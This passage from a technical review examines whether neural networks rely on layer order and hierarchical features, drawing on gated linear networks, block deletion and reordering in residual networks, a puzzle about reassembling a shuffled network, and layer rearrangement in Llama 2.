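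Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested whether the number of gates alone could explain this by training 16 of those single-hidden-layer networks for 2,000 passes through the data and combining their outputs. The ensemble has 16 layers' worth of shallow gates, about as many as the VGG version, but it adds up the results instead of applying the gates one after another. It scored about 10 points lower. The comparison is loose because the two systems also differ in other ways, but it fits the theory that the weight network needs depth to multiply gates.

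Linear gates reduce accuracy, though. The fairest baseline is the network with ReLU gates, since it has the same two halves and the same constant input. With VGG, the DLGN's accuracy is 6.0 points lower than this baseline on CIFAR-10 and 9.0 points lower on CIFAR-100. With ResNet, it is 5.4 and 8.3 points lower. The error rate with VGG on CIFAR-10 rises from 7% to 13%.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh describe this more favourably, saying that the DLGN recovers more than 83.5% of the performance of the best ordinary networks. That figure is the ratio of 61.5 to 73.4, the worst case in the table. They also call the DLGN a rearrangement of the computations in a ReLU network rather than an alternative architecture. This is hard to accept, because a rearrangement would give the same answers as the ReLU network. The DLGN is a different model, and explaining how it reaches an answer does not explain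 how a ReLU network does. Lakshminarayanan and Singh acknowledge that the gap is large and that the role of the ReLUs in the gating network needs study.

The gap is evidence that non-linear gates help on these images, but it doesn't show that they help by building edges into parts and parts into objects. A ReLU gating network can bend its boundaries, and a few bends might be enough. One could test this by computing each mask with its own network of one hidden ReLU layer. If accuracy returned to 93%, the gates would need non-linearity but not a long hierarchy.

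### Max-pooling brings the layers back

With max-pooling in place of average pooling, the VGG version of the DLGN reaches 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 69.1% on CIFAR-100, 0.9 and 1.4 points below the network with ReLU gates. (The text of the 2022 paper swaps these two figures, but its table must be right, since 92.1% on CIFAR-100 would be far above the ordinary network's 73.4%.) These small gaps don't by themselves show that layered features contribute almost nothing.

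Max-pooling is itself non-linear, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues acknowledge. They call it "benign" because it acts directly on the input, whereas a ReLU acts on a weighted sum of the input. Pooling would act directly on the input if the network pooled the raw pixels. But in VGG, each pooling layer comes after convolutional layers, so it picks the largest of several weighted sums, and the next layers combine the values it picked.

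XOR again makes the difference visible. Suppose one feature map holds $x_1$ and $x_2$ at two neighbouring positions and another map holds $-x_1$ and $-x_2$. Pooling each map and adding the results gives

$$\max(x_1, x_2) + \max(-x_1, -x_2) = |x_1 - x_2|$$

which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single gate in the next layer can now compute XOR, which no half-space test can do, but it depends on what the pooling layer found. A gating network with max-pooling can therefore build features in layers.

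Even without gates, max-pooling raises the accuracy of a purely linear VGG network on CIFAR-10 from 37.8% to 88.3%, slightly above the accuracy of the DLGN with linear gates and average pooling. In the ResNet, the DLGN with linear gates does better than the linear network with max-pooling. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues leave the reason for the boost to future work. The max-pooling results are weak evidence against layered features. If anything, they show that VGG recovers most of the lost accuracy once its gates can depend on earlier non-linear steps.

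### Why would depth help a linear gating network?

Deep linear gates do better than shallow ones in all four columns, by 2.1 and 5.2 points with VGG and by 7.8 and 12.7 points with ResNet. This seems odd, because a composition of linear maps is itself linear. Lakshminarayanan and Singh noticed an advantage of about 6 points on CIFAR-100 but did not explain it.

Receptive fields are one possible reason. A gate computed by a single 3 by 3 convolution depends on only 9 pixels. Stacking convolutions widens this window, because each layer combines neighbouring outputs of the layer before, and pooling widens it further. In a standard VGG-16, the window at the sixth of the 13 convolutional layers is 32 pixels wide, the width of a whole CIFAR image. Deep linear gates could therefore depend on the overall layout of a picture, while shallow gates could depend only on local patches. Depth would then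 help by widening the window, without building a hierarchy of features.

Training could also account for the difference. Even if two networks can represent the same linear maps, gradient descent may lead them to different ones. In a deep linear network, changing $W_1$ shifts the gates of every layer at once, whereas separate shallow maps change independently. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the difference between deep and shallow linear networks in general to optimisation. This explanation applies to fully connected networks, but for convolutional ones it assumes that the windows are equally large. Giving the shallow maps windows as wide as those of the deep layers would distinguish between the two explanations.

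### Half-spaces as features

Lorik and colleagues used the DLGN to argue that the hierarchical view is probably wrong, and so is the kernel view, in which networks learn no features. They propose that a network learns non-linear features early in training, while its error is still high, and later combines them linearly. These features are the regions where paths are active.

They first checked that a DLGN is a reasonable stand-in for a ReLU network. The table collects their CIFAR-10 results for five-layer networks.

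| | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | 96.3 | 72.17 |
| Linear gates, image as input | 85.3 | 73.2 |
| Linear gates, constant input | 84.9 | 72.2 |
| Deep linear network | 42.3 | 40.79 |

Linear gates don't reduce test accuracy here, but judging by the training results, this may not carry over to better networks. The ReLU network fits its training images much more closely and then loses 24 points on new ones, compared with about 12 for the DLGN, so its extra flexibility goes largely into memorising. In larger networks, which generalise better, the ReLU versions are again more accurate. Lorik and colleagues report 91% for a ReLU ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and 86% for its DLGN counterpart, and 94% and 89% for ResNet-110. On CIFAR-100, the DLGN versions trail by 5 and 6 points.

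In their main experiment, the inputs are points on a circle, and the number to predict varies slowly along the top half and rapidly along the bottom half. They trained a ReLU network and a DLGN, each with five layers of 16 units, along with a DLGN whose random gates stayed fixed. The first two brought the error below 0.01 in about 200 passes through the data. The DLGN with fixed gates needed more than 2,000, and after 8,000 its predictions for the top half still had rapid wiggles.

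The number of active paths that pairs of points share shows what the gates had learned. By the third pass, when the error had only halved, both trained networks had many more active paths on the smooth half than on the other, and this pattern changed little afterward. Letting the gates change during training made learning about ten times faster, which is evidence against the pure kernel view. The result is weaker evidence against the hierarchical view, because a wavy function on a circle has no hierarchy to learn.

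Lorik and colleagues then drew the half-space in which each DLGN unit is active. After training, many units in the later layers had nearly the same half-space. Three of the four units shown from the last layer are active on roughly the top half of the circle. Units in every layer of a DLGN perform the same kind of test, so this clustering cannot come from later units computing more complex features. Differences between early and late layers therefore don't establish a hierarchy on their own.

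They read the clustering as a sign that gradient descent allocates more paths to the easier region. To test this on images, they took pictures of clothing in ten classes and left the labels of five classes intact. They divided each of the other five into five clusters of similar pictures and gave the 25 clusters random labels. As they expected, the classes with intact labels consistently had more active paths. They regard this as a weakness of gradient descent, because it allocates the most paths to the part of the task that needs them least.

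Banerjee and colleagues trained DLGNs on artificial data and also found that gates in later layers moved most during training, while those in the first layer barely moved. When they gave each layer its own direct linear map, the first-layer gates moved too, so they attribute the earlier result to the way a deep linear network stores its gates. A gate in the fourth layer depends on four weight matrices and a gate in the first on only one, so the later gate has more ways to move. The clustering on the circle may have the same cause.

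The task on the artificial data was also hierarchical. Banerjee and colleagues labelled 30,000 points in 100 dimensions with a decision tree of 15 yes-or-no questions, each a half-space test. Each point goes through four of them, starting at the root, and each answer decides which question comes next. Before training, none of the DLGN's 80 gates was closer than 1.17 to any question, on a scale where unrelated boundaries are typically about 1.41 apart. After training, each of the 15 questions had a gate within about 0.1. Thirteen gates lay within 0.3 of the root question, which is notable because the answer to that question alone gives almost no information about the label.

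The DLGN found this structure even though its gates do not depend on one another. This was possible because each leaf of the tree is the set of inputs that pass four tests, and the order of the tests does not matter. A network can therefore learn hierarchical data without computing hierarchically. However, this tree suits the DLGN unusually well because the tree and the gates use the same kind of test. Recognizing an object in a photograph may depend on how its parts are arranged, and the network would first have to detect those parts.

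### Do pathways learn one at a time?

Linear gates are relevant to what a gating network has to compute, but not to the claim that training goes path by path. Evaluating that claim requires equations for training itself, which Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) derived for gated deep linear networks in *The Neural Race Reduction*. These networks resemble the weight network of a deep gated network, except that the researchers specify the gates for each example as part of the data instead of having a network learn them. In the paper, a *pathway* is a route through whole groups of units, so a network may have only a few.

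Let $W_e$ be the matrix of weights between two groups. Under gradient descent with very small steps, it changes at the rate

$$\tau \frac{dW_e}{dt} = \sum_{p \text{ through } e} W_{\text{after}}^{\top}\; E_p\; W_{\text{before}}^{\top}$$

Here $\tau$ sets the time scale, and $W_{\text{before}}$ and $W_{\text{after}}$ are the products of the matrices before and after $W_e$ on pathway $p$. $E_p$ relates the remaining error to the pathway's inputs, averaged over the data and counting only examples for which the pathway is on. Every pathway through a matrix therefore adds its own correction to that matrix.

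This is the most exact available version of the learning claim. The sum is over pathways, but they share weights, as the single-unit paths of a ReLU network do. They also share the error, so once one pathway has explained part of it, the others can no longer learn from that part.

The shared error is what creates a race. A small calculation, not taken from the paper, shows how it works. Two pathways of two weights each start from the same input and add up to one output, which should equal the input. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be their weight products, and suppose pathway 1 learns twice as fast. If the two weights on each pathway start equal, then

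$$\frac{du_1}{dt} = 4u_1(1 - u_1 - u_2), \qquad \frac{du_2}{dt} = 2u_2(1 - u_1 - u_2)$$

in suitable units of time. Learning stops when $u_1 + u_2 = 1$. If both products start at 0.001, pathway 1 ends at 0.97 and pathway 2 at 0.03. A twofold advantage in speed has become almost complete dominance, because each pathway grows in proportion to its current size until the error runs out. If both start at 0.3, they end at 0.58 and 0.42, and there is hardly a race.

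According to Saxe and colleagues, other things being equal, a pathway learns faster if its inputs are strongly correlated with the correct outputs, and a matrix learns faster if more pathways run through it. They studied a routing task in which a network has to connect any of $M$ groups of inputs to any of $M$ groups of outputs. The network can use a separate hidden route for each of the $M^2$ combinations or send them all through one shared hidden layer. In their equations with $M = 10$, when the weights and the error are the same, the shared hidden weights change 100 times as fast as the separate ones, and the input and output weights 10 times as fast, so the network learns the shared solution.

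Sharing also helped the network with new combinations. Once training covered about 40% of the routes, the network handled the others nearly as well. Saxe and colleagues confirmed this using rotated MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and permuted output labels. The network generalized this way only when its initial weights were small. With large initial weights, it learned the trained routes but failed on the rest.

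This dependence on the initial weights makes it hard to combine the race with the neural path kernel. The kernel theory describes very wide networks whose weights barely change during training, as also happens when the initial weights are large. The race takes place when the weights start small and grow a lot. Both theories describe learning in terms of paths, but they hold under opposite conditions, so evidence for one does not support the other.

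The exact reduction to a race also requires that the correlations in the data that different pathways receive have the same underlying directions, and that the weights start out aligned with those directions. In simulations, networks that started with small random weights still followed the predictions closely. The size of the training steps may matter more. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that large steps override the winner-takes-all outcome in linear networks with parallel pathways. Training with large steps cannot settle at a solution if the error rises too steeply around it, so the network has to spread features more evenly across its pathways. Dominance by a single pathway is therefore partly a result of assuming very small steps.

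### From given gates to ReLU networks

ReLU networks set their own gates, so the race equations do not apply to them directly. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) looked for a gated linear network that gives the same output as a given ReLU network on every training example at every moment of training. Such a network always exists, because it can copy the ReLU network's gates. But the copy explains something only if the gates fall into a few patterns, so that training can be described as a race between a few pathways.

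The first task was a version of XOR with a third input that separates the two classes by a margin of $2\Delta$. A network can solve it with two pathways, one for each class, or with four, one for each example. The equations predict that the two-pathway solution is faster when $\Delta$ is above $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82, and the four-pathway solution is faster when it is below. In simulations, a ReLU network with 128 hidden units learned whichever solution was faster. At smaller margins, it therefore learned a non-linear boundary even though a linear one would have worked.

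The proof concerns a different task, in which the network receives an object and one of three contexts and must list the object's properties in that context. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Jarvis and colleagues proved that only one arrangement of gates reproduces the course of training, apart from trivial changes such as renumbering units. It is also the fastest arrangement such a network can implement. The last step of the proof compares the two remaining candidates by simulation. The winning arrangement has one pathway that is always on and three that are each on in two of the three contexts, so no unit serves only one context.

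This comes closer to supporting the learning claim than anything in the gated-network experiments, because it shows an actual ReLU network learning through identifiable pathways at different speeds. But the network has only one hidden layer, so the result can't distinguish learning by paths from learning layer by layer. The pathways are also four large groups of units, whereas the path sum has billions of single-unit paths.

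Jarvis and colleagues also tested a network with a second hidden layer, but had no proof for it. The alignment assumption failed, and training curves differed among 100 runs, though a gated linear network still reproduced the typical curve and a similar amount of variation. The always-on pathway emerged after about 500 passes through the data, and the context pathways only after about 12,000. Every unit in the first hidden layer stayed on for every example, so that layer acted as a linear map. Each gate in the second layer was therefore a half-space test on the input, as in a DLGN, although nothing had prevented the network from building layered gates. The task is tiny compared with image recognition, and the method may not extend far beyond it. Jarvis and colleagues point out that a network that needs many pathways is as hard to understand through its pathways as through its individual units.

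## What happens when blocks of a trained residual network are deleted or reordered?

The gated-network experiments fixed the order of the masks before training. In 2016, Veit and colleagues deleted or reordered the blocks of ordinary residual networks after training. This tests the dependence claim more directly, because a trained block that depends on the output of a particular earlier block cannot adapt when that block is deleted or moved.

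### The unravelled view

Substituting the formula for a residual block into itself for three blocks gives

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\Big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)\Big)$$

Veit and colleagues call this the unravelled view. They draw the $2^3 = 8$ paths from $y_0$ to $y_3$ side by side, so the network looks like an ensemble of eight smaller networks.

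But the formula has only four terms, one for the input and one for each block, and the eight routes are nested inside those terms. Suppose the blocks work on single numbers, with $y_0 = 1$, $f_1(y_0) = 1$ and $f_2(y) = \text{ReLU}(y - 1.5)$. Block 2 receives $1 + 1 = 2$ and outputs 0.5. It would output 0 if it received only one of the two ones, so the 0.5 can't be attributed to either the route through block 1 or the route that skips it.

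If all three blocks were linear, with $f_i(y) = A_i y$, the output would be $(I + A_3)(I + A_2)(I + A_1)\,y_0$, where $I$ leaves its input unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets would give eight separate terms. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* that non-linear blocks prevent this. For a real network of $n$ blocks, they obtain $2^n$ separate terms by replacing the blocks with polynomial approximations, but this leaves a remainder that in general does not vanish, however many polynomial terms they keep.

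### Deleting blocks

The main test network had 110 layers in 54 blocks and misclassified about 6% of the CIFAR-10 test images. To delete block $i$, Veit and colleagues removed $f_i$ and kept the skip connection, so the next block received $y_{i-1}$ unchanged. Deleting any single block made no noticeable difference, except for the downsampling blocks, which move the data to a coarser grid with more feature maps. Deleting one of those did only modest damage. A 200-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph dataset, gave similar results, though deleting its downsampling blocks tended to do more damage.

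Deleting any single layer from the 15-layer VGG network reduced its performance to chance. Veit and colleagues attribute the difference from residual networks to the number of paths through each network. Deleting a block from a residual network leaves half of its paths intact, but VGG has only one path, which any deletion breaks.

At least part of the contrast has a simpler explanation. In VGG, unit 5 of one layer has no particular relation to unit 5 of the next, so deleting a layer gives the following layer inputs that its weights do not fit. In a residual network, skip connections keep the meaning of each position roughly constant from block to block. VGG would therefore collapse even if the later layers did not need what the deleted layer computed, so the comparison is weaker evidence about hierarchy than it seems.

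Veit and colleagues also deleted several randomly chosen blocks at once. The error rose smoothly, to about 20% with ten blocks deleted, and accuracy dropped severely with twenty deleted. They see this gradual decline as typical of an ensemble that loses members.

The results don't fit that comparison well. Deleting ten of 54 blocks leaves $2^{44}$ paths, about 18 trillion, or one in 1,024 of the original number (the paper gives one in a million, which must be a mistake). A committee of 18 trillion largely independent members should be practically as accurate as one a thousand times larger, yet the network's error more than tripled. Either the paths are far from independent or most of them contribute very little.

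### Reordering blocks

In the reordering experiment, Veit and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks and measured the disruption with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every pair of blocks keeps its original order and $-1$ if every pair is reversed. The error again rose smoothly as the correlation fell. They found this surprising because the swaps move later, supposedly higher-level operations in front of earlier ones.

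The swaps were quite mild, however. Even at the lowest correlation tested, 0.84, only 8% of all pairs of blocks were out of order. Two blocks can change places only if their inputs and outputs have the same shape, so each swap took place within one of the network's three groups, and the downsampling blocks never moved. Shuffling each group at random would put about 15% of pairs out of order, and reversing each group about 30%. The experiment shows that a trained residual network tolerates moderate local disorder. Like the mask reversals in the large gated networks, it provides no evidence about whether the order of the groups matters.

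### Short paths and effective depth

Veit and colleagues argue that most paths hardly count because they are too long. They tested this on gradients, where the path expansion is exact even for whole blocks, as Chen and colleagues note. If $J_i$ is the derivative of $f_i$ at the input it receives, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y_3}{\partial y_0} = (I + J_3)(I + J_2)(I + J_1)$$

and this product does multiply out into eight terms. Each $J_i$ still depends on all the earlier blocks, since they determine the input at which one takes the derivative.

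They ran images forward through the whole trained network. In the backward pass, they picked $k$ blocks at random, sent the gradient through those blocks, and used the skip connections everywhere else. They repeated this 1,000 times for each path length $k$. The gradient at the input shrank roughly exponentially with $k$. They then multiplied the average gradient size for each length by the number of paths of that length.

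Over 95% of the paths run through 19 to 35 blocks, but almost all of the gradient came from the 0.45% of paths that run through 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers). A simple model in which each block on a path multiplies the gradient by about 0.26 gives the same range, with the total peaking at 11 blocks. The measurement adds up gradient sizes and ignores their directions, so it misses any partial cancellation between paths.

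If only these *effective paths* matter, the effect of deleting ten blocks is easier to understand. The table shows the share of paths that avoid every deleted block, calculated with a formula from Veit and colleagues.

| Blocks deleted | Paths through 5 blocks | Paths through 11 blocks | Paths through 17 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 80% | 69% |
| 10 | 34% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 9% | 0.3% | 0.005% |

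Deleting one block leaves most of the effective paths, while deleting twenty leaves few. This is roughly consistent with the observed errors, but the table relies on the assumption that surviving paths work as they did before, which is itself in question.

To test whether long paths are necessary, Veit and colleagues trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images, which centres the path lengths on 11.5 blocks. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, a difference that was not statistically significant, so training can evidently do without the long paths. But 23 blocks contain 46 layers, three times as many as the VGG network, and they always ran in their original order. Omitting blocks at random also trains each block to work when earlier blocks are missing. A related method, stochastic depth, also omits blocks at random during training,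 and a network trained that way tolerated deletions only slightly better than an ordinary one. That comparison is better evidence than the 23-block experiment that normal training already produces blocks that tolerate the deletion of others.

In *Multi-Residual Networks*, Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) went further and arranged most of the blocks in parallel, adding the outputs of several residual functions that all receive the same input, so that none can use another's result. A 14-layer network with ten functions in parallel reached an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.37% for a 110-layer residual network with the same number of weights. An 8-layer version with 23 functions in parallel reached 7.37%. Most of the 110-layer network's 54 sequential steps are therefore unnecessary for this level of accuracy, although a few are useful. These results don't show that a trained deep network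 uses its blocks as if they were parallel.

The balance between short and long paths may also shift during training. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, modelled the error of a residual network with $p$ layers as a mixture of contributions from paths of every length $r$, with weights proportional to

$$\binom{p-1}{r-1}\,\beta^r$$

The first factor counts the ways to choose which layers to enter, and $\beta$ grows with the scale of the network's weights. In a deep network, the mixture concentrates on paths whose length is near $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the full depth. With a common weight initialization, $\beta$ equals the share of gates that are on. If half the gates are on, the dominant paths are one third of the network's depth, and they grow to two thirds if $\beta$ later rises to 2.

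Littwin and Wolf argue that training pushes $\beta$ up, mainly through batch normalization, a step that rescales each layer's outputs by an adjustable factor. In a small experiment with a ten-layer network, these factors grew during training. The effective depth would then start low, which makes early training easy, and increase later, when extra capacity is useful.

The theory assumes, as Choromanska and colleagues did, that gates open at random regardless of the input. It also borrows simplifying assumptions about the weights that Littwin and Wolf acknowledge do not hold. They write that the network is "not a real ensemble due to obvious dependencies". The theory may still be consistent with the short paths that Veit and colleagues found in a trained network, since the paths could have been even shorter at the start of training. Repeating the gradient measurement at several points during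 training would show whether they were, and repeating the deletions at the same points would show whether blocks come to depend more on one another.

### Refinement instead of an ensemble

The ensemble account doesn't explain how a block can work properly in many different sub-networks if each one gives it a different input. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) raised this question in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* and proposed that all the blocks in a group estimate the same features. In their account, the first block makes a rough estimate and the others refine it, and a new level of features begins only where the network moves to a coarser grid.

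In Greff and colleagues' account, deleting a block does little harm because the next block still receives the features it needs, only in a rougher form. Swapping two blocks does little harm for the same reason, though they expect limits, since a network could come to rely on a particular order of refinements. Their proposal still has the network computing level by level, but a 110-layer network would have three levels of features, one for each group of blocks, instead of 54. The reordering experiment does not contradict this, because it never moved a block to another group.

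Greff and colleagues tested the refinement idea on a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. For 5,000 images, they measured how far each block's features were from the values its group was converging on. The average difference was close to zero in three of the four groups, and the spread of the differences shrank from block to block in all four. Refinement predicts this pattern, but it is weak evidence, because random steps that average zero would also produce it if the target is the group's final output. Each step would bring the sum closer to its endpoint.

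Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a more precise meaning. If a block's output $F(h)$ is small compared with its input $h$, the network's error $L$ after the block is approximately

$$L(h + F(h)) \approx L(h) + F(h) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

Training lowers the error, so it should make the last term negative. Each block then moves the features slightly downhill, much as gradient descent moves the weights. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between $F(h)$ and the gradient, which is $-1$ for a step straight downhill and 0 for a step at right angles to the gradient. The cosine was consistently negative, especially in later blocks, and was about $-0.1$ in the last block of a 110-layer network. That is well beyond chance for vectors with thousands of entries, but most of the block's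 output still does not point downhill.

Jastrzębski and colleagues found a clear exception to the tolerance of deletion that Veit and colleagues had found. They built a residual network with ten blocks and no downsampling, in which the first block changed the features by up to twice their original size. Deleting the first few blocks, especially the first, was catastrophic, while deleting most of the later blocks had little effect. A version with average pooling between groups behaved the same way. In the standard 110-layer network, no deletion had a drastic effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that this network forms most of its new features in the extra convolutions on its skip connections, where the grid changes. Tolerance of deletion therefore depends on where a network forms new features, not just on whether it has skip connections.

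### How to tell the two explanations apart

A network can tolerate the deletion of a block even when its blocks depend heavily on one another, as a toy example (not from the papers) shows. The example network carries a target of 1 and an estimate that starts at 0. Each of its three blocks reads both numbers and adds half the remaining difference to the estimate, so the blocks add 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The comparison is a network with three independent blocks that always add those same amounts.

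| | All blocks | First block deleted | Last block deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining blocks | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Independent blocks | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The refining network loses less when the first block is deleted, because the second block then adds 0.5 instead of 0.25 and the third adds 0.25 instead of 0.125. How much a block adds depends on how much the earlier blocks have added, but not on any particular one of them being present. The dependence claim holds for this network even though its paths are not independent, so mild damage after a deletion cannot show that the paths form an ensemble.

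One could distinguish the explanations by comparing each later block's output before and after a deletion. The output would stay the same if the blocks are independent, but would change in a direction that reduces the error the deletion caused if they are refining blocks.

Repeating a block also helps test whether a residual network acts as an ensemble or refines an estimate step by step. In an ensemble, running the last block again would count its contribution twice, while in a refining network it should improve the estimate further. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of their 110-layer network for 20 extra steps, scaling down its output to keep the activations from exploding. Accuracy on borderline test images, where a small change could flip the answer, rose from 43% to 53%. This is weak evidence for refinement. There were only about 51 such images, so the gain amounts to about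 five correct answers, and the error measure used in training got worse on the test set as a whole.

They got a stronger result by training a 110-layer network in which all the blocks from the fifth onward in each group shared one set of weights. This worked badly until each block had its own normalization settings. The error was then 6.62%, about half a percentage point higher than the 6.13% of the ordinary network, which has three times as many weights. A 38-layer network with about as many weights as the shared-weight network had an error of 6.99%. Blocks with the same weights perform the same operation apart from normalization, so most of the shared-weight network does not rely on a sequence of different operations.

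### Does the residual kernel explain tolerance of deletion?

The theorem that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offer as a reason for the deletion results concerns a residual gated network with $b$ blocks that data can skip. Its neural path kernel is a sum:

$$\text{NPK}_{\text{res}}(x, x') = \sum_{S} \text{NPK}_S(x, x')$$

Here $S$ runs over all $2^b$ choices of blocks to enter, and $\text{NPK}_S$ is the kernel of the network that contains only those blocks. The sum holds because each path through individual units enters one particular set of blocks and so contributes to exactly one term. At infinite width, with gates that are independent of the random initial weights, the neural tangent kernel is also a sum over these sub-networks, each with a weight that depends on its number of blocks.

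The theorem does not support the inference by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues that a residual network withstands damage because intact kernels can compensate for corrupted ones. Deleting a block from an ordinary network changes later gates, but the inference fails even without that problem. A trained network's output would be a sum of contributions from the sub-networks, and training fits only the total. If half the sub-networks together contribute 3 and the other half $-2$, the total is the correct answer of 1, but losing either half ruins it. The remaining sub-networks can compensate only if their contributions are roughly right by themselves, which the theorem was supposed to explain.

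The ten-block network of Jastrzębski and colleagues shows the same thing empirically. Deleting any one block from a residual network with this layout removes half the terms in its kernel sum but leaves a sum of the same kind. Yet in the trained network, deleting the first block was catastrophic, while deleting a late one was harmless. The theorem applies equally to both deletions, so something else must account for the difference.

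### Recovering the order of 48 shuffled blocks

If the order of blocks hardly mattered, that order should be hard to reconstruct from the blocks alone. *I dropped a neural net*, a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, tests this. It provides the separated layers of a trained 48-block residual network, 10,000 rows of input data and the original network's predictions. Over 100 people have solved the puzzle, which requires putting the layers back in their exact order.

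*I Dropped a Neural Net* (Park, 2026) describes one solution. Each block consists of two layers with a ReLU between them, so Park first had to find which layers belonged together. Park multiplied the weight matrices of every possible pair and measured how strongly the product was concentrated on its diagonal. Correct pairs scored between 1.76 and 3.28, and wrong pairs never scored above 0.58, so the scores clearly identified all 48 pairs.

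The second task was to order the blocks. Park started from a rough guess, then swapped neighbouring blocks whenever this brought the predictions closer to the original ones. Three starting orders led to an exact match. The first sorted the blocks by the average size of their output on the raw data, and the second by the size of the weights in their output layer. For the third, Park took the first order, swapped each of the 1,128 pairs of blocks in turn, and ranked the blocks by the results. Swapping two neighbours changes the relative order of only that pair, so the number of swaps is an upper limit on how many pairs were in the wrong order at the start.

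| Starting order | Mean squared error at start | Swaps to exact match | Pairs out of order at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| By size of output | 0.037 | 122 | at most 10.8% |
| By size of output weights | 0.076 | 72 | at most 6.4% |
| By effect of swapping pairs | 0.003 | 37 | at most 3.3% |

The network's function therefore depends on the order of its blocks, whereas an ensemble of interchangeable members would have no preferred order. The pairwise preferences were almost perfectly consistent. Only 22 of the 17,296 trios of blocks gave a circular result, with A before B, B before C and C before A. (Park reports 0.38% because it counts each circle three times.)

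Exact recovery doesn't show that the order matters much, though, because the solvers could detect errors down to the limits of computer arithmetic. In *I dropped a neural net*, Arkved also used swaps of neighbours and ended with an error of about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. The errors just before the final swap are more informative. With a single neighbouring pair still reversed, Park's error was between 0.00005 and 0.0002. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 1, as Park's description of them as normalised suggests, they were typically off by only about 1% of a standard deviation. Swapping neighbours has so little effect because each block makes a small change to its input. Moving blocks further from their correct positions increases the error more. Arkved judged that swapping neighbours would not have been enough from a random start, and Merck (2026), in *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed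 with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD*, found that a gradient-based search got stuck in wrong orders that no small change improved. Merck succeeded in about 13,000 steps with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse order to get past these.

All three solvers found that later blocks tend to have larger weights or outputs than earlier ones. Under a simple refinement account, corrections should instead get smaller towards the end. Merck suggests that later blocks have larger weights because the running vector grows with depth. If so, their corrections could still be small relative to that vector.

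The puzzle covers only one small network with 48 input numbers, and Park suspects that its data may be synthetic. Still, the pairing step shows something the image experiments could not, which is that the second layer of a block fits only one of the 48 possible first layers. Swapping neighbouring blocks, by contrast, has almost no effect on performance. In this network, layers depend strictly on one particular earlier layer inside the blocks, where no skip connection provides another path.

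## Does layer order matter in a trained transformer?

Veit and colleagues could swap blocks in their image networks only within a group, because the data change shape between groups. Transformers do not have this limit. Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights, has 32 layers, each an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. All the layers take in and put out vectors of the same size, so they can be run in any order, which allows much harsher tests of the dependence claim.

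### Rearranging the middle of Llama 2

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) compares the layers to painters on an assembly line. Each painter receives the canvas, adds a few strokes or none, and passes it on. If all the painters understand the same kind of canvas, a manager could reorder them without ruining the picture.

Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B and on BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that fills in missing words. They first skipped single layers of Llama 2 or swapped them with their neighbours. The middle layers tolerated both changes fairly well, but the first and last few did not. They then left the layers at both ends alone and altered a whole stretch of middle layers, starting with a few at the centre and widening it step by step.

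The experiments tested Llama 2, without retraining, on five benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), ARC (science exam questions), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and LAMBADA (word prediction). Each variant's result is the median of its five benchmark scores, each rescaled so that 0 matches random guessing and 1 matches the intact model. The table lists the variants from least to most damaging.

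| Variant | What happens to the middle layers |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All receive the same input, their outputs are averaged, and the result goes through them again, three times in all |
| Random order | They run in a shuffled order (average of ten shuffles) |
| Reverse order | They run from last to first |
| Parallel | As in looped parallel, but only once |
| Skip | They do not run |
| Centre layer repeated | Copies of the centre layer replace them all |

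Scores fell gradually as the reordered stretch grew, whether its layers were shuffled or reversed. Reversing the middle 16 of 32 layers changes the relative order of 24% of all layer pairs, while the swaps in the image network changed at most 8%. Shuffling probably does better than reversing because it leaves, on average, half the pairs within the stretch in their original order, while reversing leaves none.

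The best evidence on the dependence claim comes from comparing reordering with skipping. Both kinds of reordering worked better than skipping, so at least some of the displaced layers still contributed. If a middle layer needed its exact usual input to do anything useful, running it at the wrong point would only add noise, and skipping it would work better.

The evidence from BERT is weaker because its standard evaluation includes fine-tuning, which lets the weights adapt to the new arrangement of layers. Sun and colleagues therefore also tested a version that trained only an added output layer.

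The success of the looped variant has two possible explanations. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only once others have done their part, as a painter of wheels waits until there is a car. But averaging also shrinks the layers' contributions. If $M$ layers with the functions $f_1, \dots, f_M$ all receive $x$, the average of their outputs is

$$x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)$$

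so each layer adds only $1/M$ of what it would add by itself. Repeating the step about $M$ times would restore the full amount. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of repetitions grows roughly in proportion to $M$, as this simpler explanation predicts. Adding the outputs instead of averaging them would help to separate the two.

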